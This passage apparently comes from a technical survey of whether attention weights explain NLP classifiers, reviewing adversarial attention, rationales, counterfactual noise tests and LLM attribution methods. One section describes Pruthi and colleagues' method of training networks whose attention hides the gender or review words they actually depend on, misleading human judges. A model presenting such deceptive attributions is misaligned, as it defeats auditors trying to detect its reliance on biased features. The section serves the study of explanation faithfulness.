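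Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed a stricter test, in which one complete network has to produce the alternative weights for every text. They trained a second network with a penalty for differing from the original's outputs and a reward for differing from its attention. On IMDb, this network's attention differed from the original's by 0.41 on average, while its outputs differed by only 0.014 and its accuracy was unaffected. A stronger reward raised the difference in attention to 0.62 with almost no loss of accuracy. When they dropped the reward and trained a network only to copy the original's outputs, its attention differed by 0.04.

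So the weights aren't unique, even by the stricter standard, although changing them took deliberate effort. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy this is, but their own results confirm that it can be done on IMDb. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the stricter test limits the search for alternatives, because a network that must copy the original's mistakes will tend to use the same patterns in the data. It also objects that nobody can tell whether different attention is misleading or another good explanation without knowing which explanations would be reasonable for a text. The test also may not extend to inference, since in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the same training method failed to produce different attention for inference and question answering.

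### Attention as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention at all. They fixed the attention weights so that every word got an equal share, then compared F1 scores, which measure accuracy on the positive category, with 1 being perfect. The score fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. It barely changed on two news datasets, so they excluded those from the debate, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case.

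Their next experiment comes closer to testing what a substitute for editing requires. They took the attention weights from a trained network and imposed them on a simpler model that processes each word on its own. If informative words get the larger weights, the simpler model should do better with these weights than with equal ones. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simpler model | IMDb | SST | Diabetes | Anemia |
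|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Attention from the trained network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Attention from the adversarial network | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simpler model did better with ordinary attention weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets, but the adversarial weights worked poorly on three of them. This is good evidence that attention ranks words usefully, even for a different model, and that the adversarial weights are not equally good explanations.

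This result is weaker evidence that attention picks the right words. The imposed weights came from a network that had processed the whole text, so they may have carried some information from context. More importantly, the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so a large weight on a spurious feature such as "horror" could raise the score just as one on "boring" would.

### Training a network to hide the words it uses

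Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further and trained networks whose attention avoids words that they demonstrably depend on. The researchers chose a set of "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to training:

*R* = −*λ* log(1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the total attention on the impermissible words, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when *A* is 0 and grows without limit as *A* approaches 1.

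One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender became a strong clue. A BiLSTM trained without the penalty was right 96.4 percent of the time and put 50 percent of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr.". With the penalty, its accuracy was the same, but the gender words got only 0.08 percent of the attention. When the researchers removed gender from the biographies, accuracy was 93.3 percent, so the penalised network must still have been using gender.

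In another task, Pruthi and colleagues attached a random opening sentence from Wikipedia to each film-review sentence and penalised attention to the review, which held all the evidence about sentiment. BERT has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. The largest share of attention that any head gave to the review fell from 96 percent to less than 0.01 percent, while accuracy fell only from 90.8 to 90.7 percent. The method worked less well on a BiLSTM, whose accuracy on the same task dropped from 76.9 to 60.6 percent.

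The researchers then examined how the networks did this and found both mechanisms described earlier. They used a set of biographies in which pronouns determined the label. After training a BiLSTM with the penalty, they set its attention to the pronouns to zero, and it still classified over 99 percent of the biographies correctly, because it had moved the information to neighbouring positions. A network without a BiLSTM could not move the information, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent under the same treatment. Its pronoun vectors had instead grown much larger during training, so that even a very small attention weight on them was enough.

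The experiment shows that a network's attention can be changed without changing what the network uses. This is a serious concern for attention supervision, which aims to change both. The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces deceptive attention. The unpenalised BiLSTM gave half of its attention to gender words, which made up 6.5 percent of the text, and that is a fair indication of what it relied on.

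### What people make of the highlights

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students biographies with highlighted words and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66 percent of the predictions when the highlights came from the original attention, and for none when they came from the penalised network's attention. They rated the penalised network's misleading highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the originals. Highlights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored 1.00, because most of them fell on a single uninformative word. Three people are a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly, and their answers illustrate how an attribution can be plausible without being faithful.

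*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), a larger study, is weaker evidence on this question than its title suggests. It divided 180 people into nine groups. One group saw only a classifier's predictions on photographs of birds, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. Five of these kinds were heatmaps over the image. People who saw heatmaps were no better than those who saw no explanation at predicting when the classifier would be right or wrong, and they rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness. The other three kinds of explanation scored between 6.1 and 7.4, including one that described what would have to change in the picture for the classifier to decide differently.

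Akula and Zhu call the heatmaps "attention based", but the five methods compute them from gradients, from the network's internal activations or by altering parts of the image, not from attention weights over words. Their results concern how much people learn from a heatmap, not whether attention in a text classifier is faithful. Akula and Zhu chose images because they believed attention matches importance well there, which is doubtful for actual attention weights. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2021) compared the weights an image network gives its internal features with the features' saliency, and found a Kendall correlation of about 0.05 for most images.

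### Repairing the weights

If mixing and vector size cause the trouble, one can try to correct for them. Attention rollout corrects for mixing in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's large language models. A transformer stacks many attention layers, and rollout traces the weights back through them to the original words, allowing for the content that each position carries forward unchanged. Suppose the last layer takes 0.6 of its information from the position of "boring" and 0.4 from that of "horror", but half of the information at the "boring" position came from "horror" in an earlier layer. Rollout then assigns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7 to "horror" and 0.3 to "boring". Rollout doesn't help with a BiLSTM, which mixes words through its recurrent connections rather than through attention.

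Norm-weighted attention accounts for vector size by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. If the vector for "horror" is four times as long as the one for "boring", the earlier example gives 0.98 for "horror" and 0.67 for "boring", which is the correct order. But this method ignores the vector's direction. If **θ** · **h** is zero for "film", the vector has no effect on sentiment, but norm-weighted attention would still overrate it if it were long.

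Including the gradient solves this. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, which multiplies a word's attention weight, its vector and the gradient of the output, then adds up the results over several layers. For a single attention layer, this is essentially the "contribution" row of the three-word example, and it is close to the combined ranking that Serrano and Smith tried seven years earlier. Attention is only one factor in the product, and much of the correction comes from the gradient.

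### Attention in large language models

Recent studies of larger models have also had mixed results. Huang and Chan compared raw attention from the last layer with other attributions in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on sentiment, question answering and text generation. They randomly blanked out words, with probabilities based on each method's scores. Removing the words a method rates highly should change the output a lot, and keeping them should preserve it. Earlier versions of this test favoured methods that happened to keep more words, so Huang and Chan adjusted the scores to make every method keep the same number on average.

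| Average score over five datasets | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing highly rated words: attention | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Removing highly rated words: Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| Removing highly rated words: random scores | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Keeping highly rated words: attention | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Keeping highly rated words: Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 |
| Keeping highly rated words: random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 |

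Higher is better in every row. On average, attention did about as well as random scores when the researchers removed highly rated words, and better when they kept them. It beat random scores on IMDb reviews in both models and on both tests, but on the shorter SST reviews it did worse than random at removing words in both models. The alternatives don't look much better. In the second model, Grad-ELLM beat random scores by only 0.021 at removing words, and plain saliency fell slightly below them.

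The last layer's attention is a crude choice, because a large language model has hundreds of attention heads that serve different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, answering a question about the shortest field goal in an American football report. One head attended to the field goal distances, 27, 21 and 25, while others attended to apparently unrelated words. The average attention over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word.

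Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned how much weight to give each head. They took 2,000 examples, deleted random parts of each text 32 times, and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. They then fitted one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicted the effects of the deletions. On new texts, this method did about as well as running many deletions for every text, and it consistently beat both average attention and a gradient measure. It did so even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that reason about images. It uses the attention of every head, typically 1,152 numbers, to predict the effect of blocking part of the image.

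In these experiments, attention weights did contain information about what the model used, but learning the coefficients needed to extract it took 64,000 runs of the model on altered texts. With those coefficients, attributing a new answer takes less compute than running the model once more. Attention weights combined with learned coefficients can therefore predict the results of deletion experiments with little compute, which is a more limited claim than that a large weight means an important word.

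*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives another reason for caution about single words. It measures how much different language models agree on which parts of a passage matter for a yes/no question. When importance was measured by deleting text, agreement fell from 0.451 for whole sentences to 0.168 for single words. When it was measured by average attention or rollout, agreement hardly changed. If attention followed the effects of deletion, one would expect both to fall. The paper also found that models largely agree on how much a deletion disturbs their internal representations, but not on whether it moves them towards "yes" or "no". Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show which of the two answers a deletion favours.

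### What follows for training

Even if attention weights were perfectly faithful, they would still pose a problem for training, because a faithful attribution shows whatever the network relied on, including spurious features. In the three-word example, the more faithful measures ranked "horror" first, while attention gave the most weight to "boring", the word that makes the label correct.

On Pruthi and colleagues' biographies, the ordinary BiLSTM gave half of its attention to gender words, and it did depend on them. This would help an auditor find a fault that somebody could fix. But if a developer took the most attended words as the reasons for each label and trained a second classifier to concentrate on them, they would teach it that "Ms." is a reason to call someone a physician.

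Attention weights could still be useful if networks mostly attend to words that make the label correct, as "waste" does in the review that Jain and Wallace discuss. Faithfulness tests cannot show how often this happens, because they compare the weights with the network's behaviour. A developer needs to compare the chosen words with the label, for instance by replacing the attention-selected words with random ones and retraining.

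## A test of whether the chosen words matter

Kaushik and colleagues made this comparison in their 2020 follow-up, using a procedure they call "speculative". In a noise test, a researcher replaces a chosen set of words in the training texts with random words, retrains the classifier, and checks how its accuracy changes in and out of domain. The researcher then repeats the test on all the other words. The reason for measuring both accuracies comes from a small statistical model.

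### Two features and a hidden cause

In the model, a hidden cause *z* influences two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but only *x*₁ influences the label *y*. For film reviews, *x*₁ could be how favourable the opinion words are and *x*₂ how much the review sounds like a review of a horror film. The hidden cause could be the film's budget, if cheap films are more often horror films and also attract more criticism. The equations are:

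- *x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁
- *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂
- *y* = *ax*₁ + *u*₃

Here *z* and the three *u* terms are independent random numbers with mean zero. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, and *z* and the *u* terms each have variance 1. Each feature then has variance 2, and the two features have covariance 1 because they share *z*. The covariance with *y* is 2 for *x*₁ and 1 for *x*₂, so the spurious feature predicts the label.

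A linear model predicts *y* as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Write *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the variances of the features, *C* for their covariance, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ for their covariances with *y*. Least squares gives:

- *w*₁ = (*V*₂*K*₁ − *CK*₂) / (*V*₁*V*₂ − *C*²)
- *w*₂ = (*V*₁*K*₂ − *CK*₁) / (*V*₁*V*₂ − *C*²)

With the numbers above, *w*₁ = (4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1 and *w*₂ = (2 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0. Given *x*₁, the spurious feature adds no information about *y*, so the model gives it no weight.

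This changes if the model receives *x*₁ with measurement noise. Noise with variance 1 raises *V*₁ from 2 to 3 but does not change the covariances, so the weights become 0.6 and 0.2. The spurious feature now helps because it carries information about *z*, and therefore about the part of *x*₁ that the noise obscures. Adding unit noise to *x*₂ as well raises *V*₂ to 3 and gives weights of 0.625 and 0.125, which moves the model back towards *x*₁.

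Noise on *x*₂ has this effect only when *x*₁ is noisy too. Otherwise the weights stay at 1 and 0 however noisy *x*₂ becomes. Kaushik and colleagues admit that the text of a review has no measurement noise, but they argue that a deep network trained on a limited sample represents the text imperfectly, with a similar effect. Something similar is true of an SVM that ignores word order, since it will count "bad" against a film even in "not bad at all".

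### What the model predicts

Kaushik and colleagues derive the weights but not the resulting errors. Calculating the errors requires one more assumption about the new domain. Suppose that *x*₂ keeps its variance but loses its connection to *z*, as genre words might in reviews of appliances. The table gives the average squared error on new data. The measurement noise on *x*₁ is present in both the training data and the new data, while the extra noise is only in the training data. Always predicting the average would give an error of 3.

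| Extra noise in training | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Error in-domain | Error out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.76 |
| Unit noise on *x*₂ | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.61 | 1.70 |
| Unlimited noise on *x*₂ | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Unit noise on *x*₁ | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited noise on *x*₁ | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.50 |

Unlimited noise is the closest equivalent of replacing every word in a set. Noise on the feature that matters hurts performance everywhere, but more out of domain, where the model does worse than if it had predicted the average. Noise on the spurious feature slightly hurts performance in-domain and improves it out of domain. So if a method has chosen the words that make labels correct, adding noise to those words should greatly reduce out-of-domain performance, and adding noise to the rest should improve it.

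In this model, counterfactual editing cuts the connection between *z* and *x*₁. Both *C* and *K*₂ fall to zero, so *w*₂ is zero even when *x*₁ is noisy.

A reviewer usually has an opinion first and then chooses words to express it, so the causation may run from the label to the words. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also analyze an anticausal version, in which the label *y* causes *x*₁ and another hidden attribute, such as genre, causes *x*₂. The hidden cause *z* influences both the label and the genre. With all coefficients and variances at 1 and no added noise, the weights are 0.625 on *x*₁ and 0.125 on *x*₂. The spurious feature always helps a little because the opinion words are an imperfect sign of the opinion. Unit noise on *x*₁ changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.18, and unit noise on *x*₂ changes them to 0.64 and 0.09. The predictions are the same as before, and they no longer depend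 on measurement noise.

### Edited, highlighted and automatically selected words

Kaushik and colleagues replaced between 10 and 100 percent of the chosen words, in steps of ten, retrained the classifiers, and tested them on unaltered texts. For the 1,707 original IMDb reviews, they used three sets of chosen words: those that editors had changed, those that a BiLSTM attended to, and those with high saliency scores. For Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, they used the annotators' rationales. The table shows the SVM's accuracy, in percent, after they replaced all the words in a set.

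| Chosen words | Test reviews | No noise | Noise on chosen words | Noise on other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| Edited | Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| Attention-selected | IMDb | 87.8 | 83.6 | 77.3 |
| Attention-selected | Yelp | 79.9 | 75.9 | 74.4 |
| Saliency-selected | IMDb | 87.8 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Saliency-selected | Yelp | 79.9 | 72.2 | 78.6 |
| Rationales | Zaidan and colleagues' | 87.5 | 76.5 | 50.0 |
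| Rationales | Yelp | 76.2 | 59.3 | 61.6 |

The edited words behave as the model predicts. Noise on them lowered accuracy by 11 points in-domain and 28 on Yelp, while noise on the other words lowered it by 10 points in-domain and raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. On Amazon reviews, the SVM's accuracy fell from 73.2 to 46.5 percent with noise on the edited words, which is worse than guessing, and rose to 76.9 percent with noise on the others. On tweets, it fell from 62.5 to 50.1 percent with noise on the edited words and rose to 66.4 percent with noise on the others.

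The attention-selected words match neither prediction. Noise on them caused a loss of about four points on both IMDb and Yelp, and noise on the remaining words caused a larger loss on both. Kaushik and colleagues group saliency with attention as not following the predictions, but the saliency-selected words came closer, since noise on them hurt more on Yelp than noise on the rest. However, the loss was smaller on Yelp than in-domain, the reverse of what the model predicts, and noise on the rest gave no gain on Yelp.

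For the rationales, the two Yelp figures are only 2.3 points apart, compared with almost 30 for the edited words. This is partly because full noise on everything except the highlights leaves a review made mostly of random words, and the SVM's in-domain accuracy fell to 50 percent, the level of guessing. The results at half noise are more informative. Replacing half of the highlighted words or half of the other words lowered in-domain accuracy to about 83 percent in both cases. But on Yelp, noise on the highlighted words reduced accuracy from 76.2 to 68.8 percent, while noise on the other words raised it to 77.4. The highlights therefore show the predicted pattern at moderate noise, although the gain is small.

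The revised IMDb reviews show more directly what the SVM learned instead. After full noise on the edited words, its accuracy on these reviews dropped from 51.8 to 17.1 percent, evidently because it had come to depend on words like "horror", which the editors had left in place when they revised the reviews to fit the opposite label. This test favours the edited words, because the same group of editors chose the words and wrote the test reviews. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators had no part in those reviews, but noise on their rationales still reduced accuracy on them from 46.1 to 30.9 percent, while noise on the other words raised it to 54.0 percent.

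### Results for neural networks

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test on three neural networks. For Zaidan and colleagues' longer reviews, they replaced BERT with Longformer, a similar pretrained network that accepts longer texts. The table shows accuracy on Yelp after full noise.

| Classifier | Chosen words | No noise | Noise on chosen words | Noise on other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Edited | 71.2 | 46.4 | 75.4 |
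| BiLSTM | Attention-selected | 71.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| BiLSTM | Saliency-selected | 71.2 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| BERT | Edited | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| BERT | Attention-selected | 83.7 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| BERT | Saliency-selected | 83.7 | 82.7 | 53.1 |
| Longformer | Rationales | 88.6 | 62.2 | 84.7 |
| Longformer | Attention-selected | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.4 |
| Longformer | Saliency-selected | 88.6 | 61.7 | 61.5 |

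With the edited words, the BiLSTM's results fully matched the prediction, while BERT's matched half of it. Noise on the edited words lowered BERT's score most, but noise on the other words also lowered it by 14 points on Yelp, 14 on Amazon and 18 on tweets, possibly because BERT, unlike an SVM, represents each word in its context, and random words destroy the context of the remaining words. BERT may also have had less to gain if pretraining had already protected it from spurious patterns.

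BERT's accuracy hardly depended on the attention-selected words. With 90 percent of them replaced, it scored 85.4 percent on Yelp, slightly above its score with none replaced. The drop to 68.9 percent when all of them were replaced looks like a misprint, because accuracy on IMDb, Amazon and tweets barely changed at that step.

Longformer separated the rationales from the other words far better than the SVM did. Full noise on the highlights lowered its Yelp accuracy by 26.4 points, while full noise on all the other words lowered it by 3.9. At 50 or 60 percent noise on the other words, its Yelp accuracy rose slightly, to 89.9 percent. The SVM's narrow gap therefore reflects the SVM itself, or the extreme amount of noise, more than the quality of the highlights. Neither attention nor saliency produced such a separation.

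The BiLSTM trained on Zaidan and colleagues' reviews gave the most striking result for highlighting. Trained on the unaltered reviews, it scored 80.3 percent in-domain but 50.5 percent on Yelp, about what guessing would give. Trained on the same reviews with every unhighlighted word replaced, it scored 57.7 percent in-domain and 70.0 percent on Yelp.

### Results for inference

For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI pairs with human rationales. Many pairs have only one or two highlighted words, which leaves little room to vary the noise, so they kept only pairs with at least ten. No neutral pair has that many, so the task became a choice between entailment and contradiction. Many of the remaining pairs had more highlighted words than unhighlighted ones. As a check, they repeated the test on pairs where the two counts were within 30 percent of each other.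 The MNLI figures below are for the first of MNLI's two test sets.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | No noise | Noise on rationales | Noise on other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten highlighted words | SNLI | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 |
| At least ten highlighted words | MNLI | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 |
| Similar numbers of both | SNLI | 90.0 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Similar numbers of both | MNLI | 74.1 | 54.6 | 61.9 |

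In the main experiment, noise on the highlighted words reduced MNLI accuracy to little better than guessing, while noise on the others lowered it by only five points. But the check shows that much of this difference came from the number of words, because the gap on MNLI shrank from 17.5 points to 7.3 when similar numbers of both received noise. Noise on the other words also no longer looked harmless out of domain, lowering accuracy by 12 points on MNLI and 15 on SNLI. The highlighted words still mattered more, but there is no sign that removing the rest helps. The paper has no inference results for attention or saliency, so the test cannot compare them with human highlights on this task.

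### Unequal numbers of words

The sentiment results have the same problem in the other direction. A film review has many more unhighlighted words than highlighted ones, so replacing "all the other words" destroys far more text. On their graphs, Kaushik and colleagues mark the noise level at which the two numbers match, but they include no control that replaces the same number of randomly chosen words.

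In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) hide the words that a measure ranks highest, retrain the model, and compare the result with a control in which they hide the same number of random words. The test measures faithfulness, so a low score after retraining counts in a measure's favour even if the words it found were spurious. Across eight datasets and two kinds of network, they found that no measure, including attention, was consistently better than the others.

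Madsen and colleagues also point out a difficulty with redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a retrained model can still infer the sentiment after losing "great". They address this by recalculating the ranking after each round of hiding. Annotators can't re-highlight a review after every round, so redundancy remains a problem for the noise test. Since Zaidan and colleagues' annotators could leave evidence unmarked, some opinion words were probably among the "other" words. Noise on the highlights then does less damage than it would if they were complete, and noise on the other words does more. Edits should cover the evidence more fully, because reversing a review takes thorough editing. This probably explains some of the difference between edits and highlights in the SVM results.

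The number of words cannot explain the main result, at least for the edited words. Noise on the edited words lowered the SVM's in-domain score by 11 points and noise on the other words lowered it by 10, but the two scores on Yelp were 30 points apart. If one kind of noise had destroyed more information, the gap should have appeared in-domain as well.

A similar comparison is evidence against using attention to choose the words. In Zaidan and colleagues' reviews, the SVM's in-domain accuracy was 83.0 percent after replacing half of the unhighlighted words and 82.5 percent after replacing half of the unattended words. On Yelp, its accuracy was 77.4 percent with the unhighlighted words replaced but only 64.9 percent with the unattended words replaced. The unattended words must have included many that people would have highlighted.

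### Whose attention?

The attention-selected words all came from a BiLSTM, but the test also used them to train SVMs, BERT and Longformer. This is a smaller problem here than it would be for explaining BERT's predictions, where using another model's attention would make no sense, because a word that makes a review negative does so for every classifier. When Kaushik and colleagues retrained a BiLSTM, the same kind of network that had selected the words, the unattended words still mattered more.

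The test cannot show whether better attention would have produced better results. The BiLSTM started from random word embeddings, saw only 1,707 reviews, and reached 81.5 percent accuracy on IMDb. When trained on Zaidan and colleagues' reviews, it scored no better than guessing on Yelp, so its attention was unlikely to pick out words that carry over to other datasets. The BiLSTM also mixes information from neighbouring words into each position, but the test replaces only the word at the attended position. Kaushik and colleagues give no cut-off for how much attention a word needed to count as chosen. The results are good evidence against using this network's attention, but weaker evidence against using attention from a large pretrained model, which nobody had tried in this test.

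### Errors in the published figures

Several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Kaushik and colleagues write that Longformer gained 3.9 points on Yelp when they replaced all the unhighlighted words, but their full results show that it fell 3.9 points, from 88.6 to 84.7 percent. Its largest gain at any noise level was 1.3 points. They also write that the SVM lost 17.3 points in-domain from the same noise, but the full results show a loss of 37.5 points for the SVM and 17.3 for Longformer.

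In the tables for Zaidan and colleagues' reviews, all 55 of the SVM's results with noise on attention-selected words are identical to those with noise on saliency-selected words. Two different methods are unlikely to choose words with exactly the same effect on five test sets, so at least one set of results is probably a copy. In the attention table, Longformer's accuracy on Amazon reviews with noise on the unattended words mostly repeats its in-domain accuracy, including an implausible 97.8 percent.

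The accuracies without noise are also doubtful. In five of the six series on the IMDb reviews, BERT's accuracy on revised reviews jumped from 82.2 percent without noise to between 91 and 93 percent with 10 percent noise. Random words are unlikely to improve a classifier that much. The 82.2 figure also appears in the 2019 paper, so the noise-free results may come from an older training run. For the SVM, every in-domain figure in the edited-word test corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 245, the size of the tuning set, rather than out of the 488 test reviews. This may be why the SVM's noise-free accuracy is 87.8 percent here but 80.0 percent elsewhere in the same paper.

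None of these errors affects the central contrast, in which noise on edited words reduced Yelp accuracy to about the level of guessing for the SVM, the BiLSTM and BERT. But they make differences of a few points unreliable, especially for the BiLSTM. Its Amazon accuracy with noise on saliency-selected words was 46.6, 72.8, 66.9 and then 49.7 percent as the noise increased from 10 to 40 percent.

### Do causal features carry over better?

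The noise test assumes that a classifier relying on the words that make a label correct will do better in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the general form of this assumption on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, such as predicting diabetes from survey answers. For each task they made a short list of features that almost certainly influence the outcome and a longer list of features that arguably do. They then trained many kinds of model on each list and on all the features.

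In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the best accuracy both in and out of domain, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, the models limited to the clearest causes did little more than predict the most common outcome. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes also improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks that had such features. High blood pressure, for instance, is often a result of diabetes rather than a cause, but it still helps predict diabetes.

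Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Only a few clearly beat the full set, all in a task about whether students answer a question correctly, and all of those left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is an obvious cause of a correct answer, so even these exceptions don't support relying on causes.

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose *y* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + noise, and the dataset lacks *c*₁ but contains *x* = *c*₁ − *c*₂ + noise, which has no effect on *y*. If every variable on the right has variance 1, predicting from *c*₂ alone gives an average squared error of 2. Adding *x* reduces the error to 1.5, because *x* and *c*₂ together provide information about *c*₁. If a new domain adds noise with variance *v* to *x*, the error becomes 1.5 + *v*/4, so including *x* still helps as long as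 *v* is below 2.

The same trade-off exists in Kaushik and colleagues' model, where *x*₂ stands in for the part of *x*₁ that the measurement noise hides. The error table applies to a new domain that completely breaks the connection between *x*₂ and *z*. If the new domain preserves more than about 58 percent of the covariance from this connection, the model that uses *x*₂ has the smaller error, and adding noise to the spurious feature would increase the out-of-domain error. A failed prediction in a noise test can therefore mean that the method chose the wrong words, or that the spurious words still help predict the label in the new domain.

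Researchers disagree about how often spurious associations still work out of domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular tests of out-of-domain accuracy do not change these associations enough to do any harm. The sign of this is that models with higher in-domain accuracy also do better out of domain. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that averaging can also hide the harm. Within standard test sets, they identified subsets, some containing more than half of the examples, on which models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have lower out-of-domain accuracy.

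Yelp and Amazon are reasonable tests for a classifier trained on film reviews, because as noise on the unedited words increased, the SVM's accuracy fell on IMDb and rose on both. The change from films to restaurants or appliances is also large, and Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) prove for linear regression, in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, that causal knowledge is most useful under large changes. Text also has an advantage over survey data, since a review normally contains everything a reader needs to judge whether it is positive, whereas a survey about diabetes omits many causes of the disease.

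Still, the evidence for the two halves of the prediction is very uneven. Without the edited words, every classifier scored more than 20 points lower on Yelp and Amazon. Without the other words, the SVM and the BiLSTM scored between 1.5 and 4.2 points higher there, but BERT scored about 14 points lower. Knowing which words matter is clearly valuable, but that doesn't justify making a pretrained network ignore all the others.

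## How highlighting helps a linear classifier

An SVM trains on labelled texts, and a highlight is not one, so training with highlights requires a way to include them. Zaidan and colleagues found one in 2007 that works with any ordinary SVM program.

### The highlighted reviews

They started with 2,000 IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative, that other researchers had collected. All the reviews had clearly high or low ratings, although many mixed praise with criticism. One of the paper's three authors highlighted 1,800 reviews, and the remaining 200 became the test set. This author already knew each review's label and only had to mark passages that supported it, averaging 8.55 per review.

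The guidelines asked for "enough rationales to provide convincing support", and the sample highlights included "don't go see this movie" and "Yawn. Yawn. Yawn."

### Contrast examples

Zaidan and colleagues made what they call contrast examples by deleting one highlight at a time from each review, so a review with eight highlights gives eight contrast examples. A good classifier should be less sure of the label after the deletion, because a piece of evidence is gone. Unlike an edited review, a contrast example has no label of its own, since a negative review that loses one of its eight criticisms is still negative.

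Let **x** be the list of numbers that represents a review, *y* its label (+1 or −1), **v** one of its contrast examples and **w** the classifier's weights. Training then has two kinds of requirement:

- Ordinary: *y*(**w** · **x**) ≥ 1
- Contrast: *y*(**w** · **x** − **w** · **v**) ≥ *µ*

The original must therefore beat the contrast example by a margin *µ*. Real data rarely allow a classifier to meet every requirement, so the SVM minimises

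½‖**w**‖² + *C* Σ (ordinary shortfalls) + *C*′ Σ (contrast shortfalls)

where *C* and *C*′ set the price of falling short. Zaidan and colleagues chose *µ* and both prices by testing different values on held-out training reviews.

Dividing the contrast requirement by *µ* gives *y*(**w** · (**x** − **v**)/*µ*) ≥ 1, which has the same form as the ordinary requirement. So (**x** − **v**)/*µ* can join the training set as a "pseudoexample" with the label *y* and the penalty *C*′. The only adjustment is that pseudoexamples leave out the constant that an SVM usually adds to every score, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

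### A two-word review

In the negative review "boring horror", the word "boring" is highlighted. Deleting it leaves "horror", so the difference between the full review and the shortened one is "boring". If *µ* is 1, the pseudoexample is equivalent to a one-word negative review, "boring". The table shows the weights that an SVM without a constant would learn if it had to meet every requirement. The review now needs a score of −1 instead of the −2 in the earlier examples, so the weights start at half their earlier size.

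| Training | Weight on "boring" | Weight on "horror" |
|---|---|---|
| No highlight | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Highlight, *µ* = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Highlight, *µ* = 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Highlight, *µ* = 1 | −1 | 0 |

With a large enough margin, the highlight moves all the weight to "boring", as the counterfactual edit did. But it removes the weight from "horror" only indirectly, because "boring" now predicts the label without it.

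Highlighting and editing have different effects when a second negative review, "dull horror", has no highlight. Without either, the SVM gives "horror" a weight of −0.67. Highlighting "boring" in the first review (with *µ* = 1) shrinks this to −0.5, because "horror" still helps classify the second review as negative. Editing the first review into a positive "exciting horror" shrinks it to −0.25, because a negative weight on "horror" now pushes a positive review toward the wrong label.

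Deleting a highlight can also credit the wrong words, because the classifier records only whether a word occurs in a review, not how often. Suppose an annotator separately highlights "badly directed" and "badly acted" in the "Second Name" review. Deleting either one leaves the other "badly" in place, so "badly" drops out of both pseudoexamples, and the SVM learns from them that "directed" and "acted" are signs of a bad film. Such errors should mostly average out over 1,600 reviews, but they show that highlights narrow the credit assignment problem without solving it.

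### Results on film reviews

The table gives accuracy in percent on the 200 test reviews. Each figure is an average over nine overlapping training sets.

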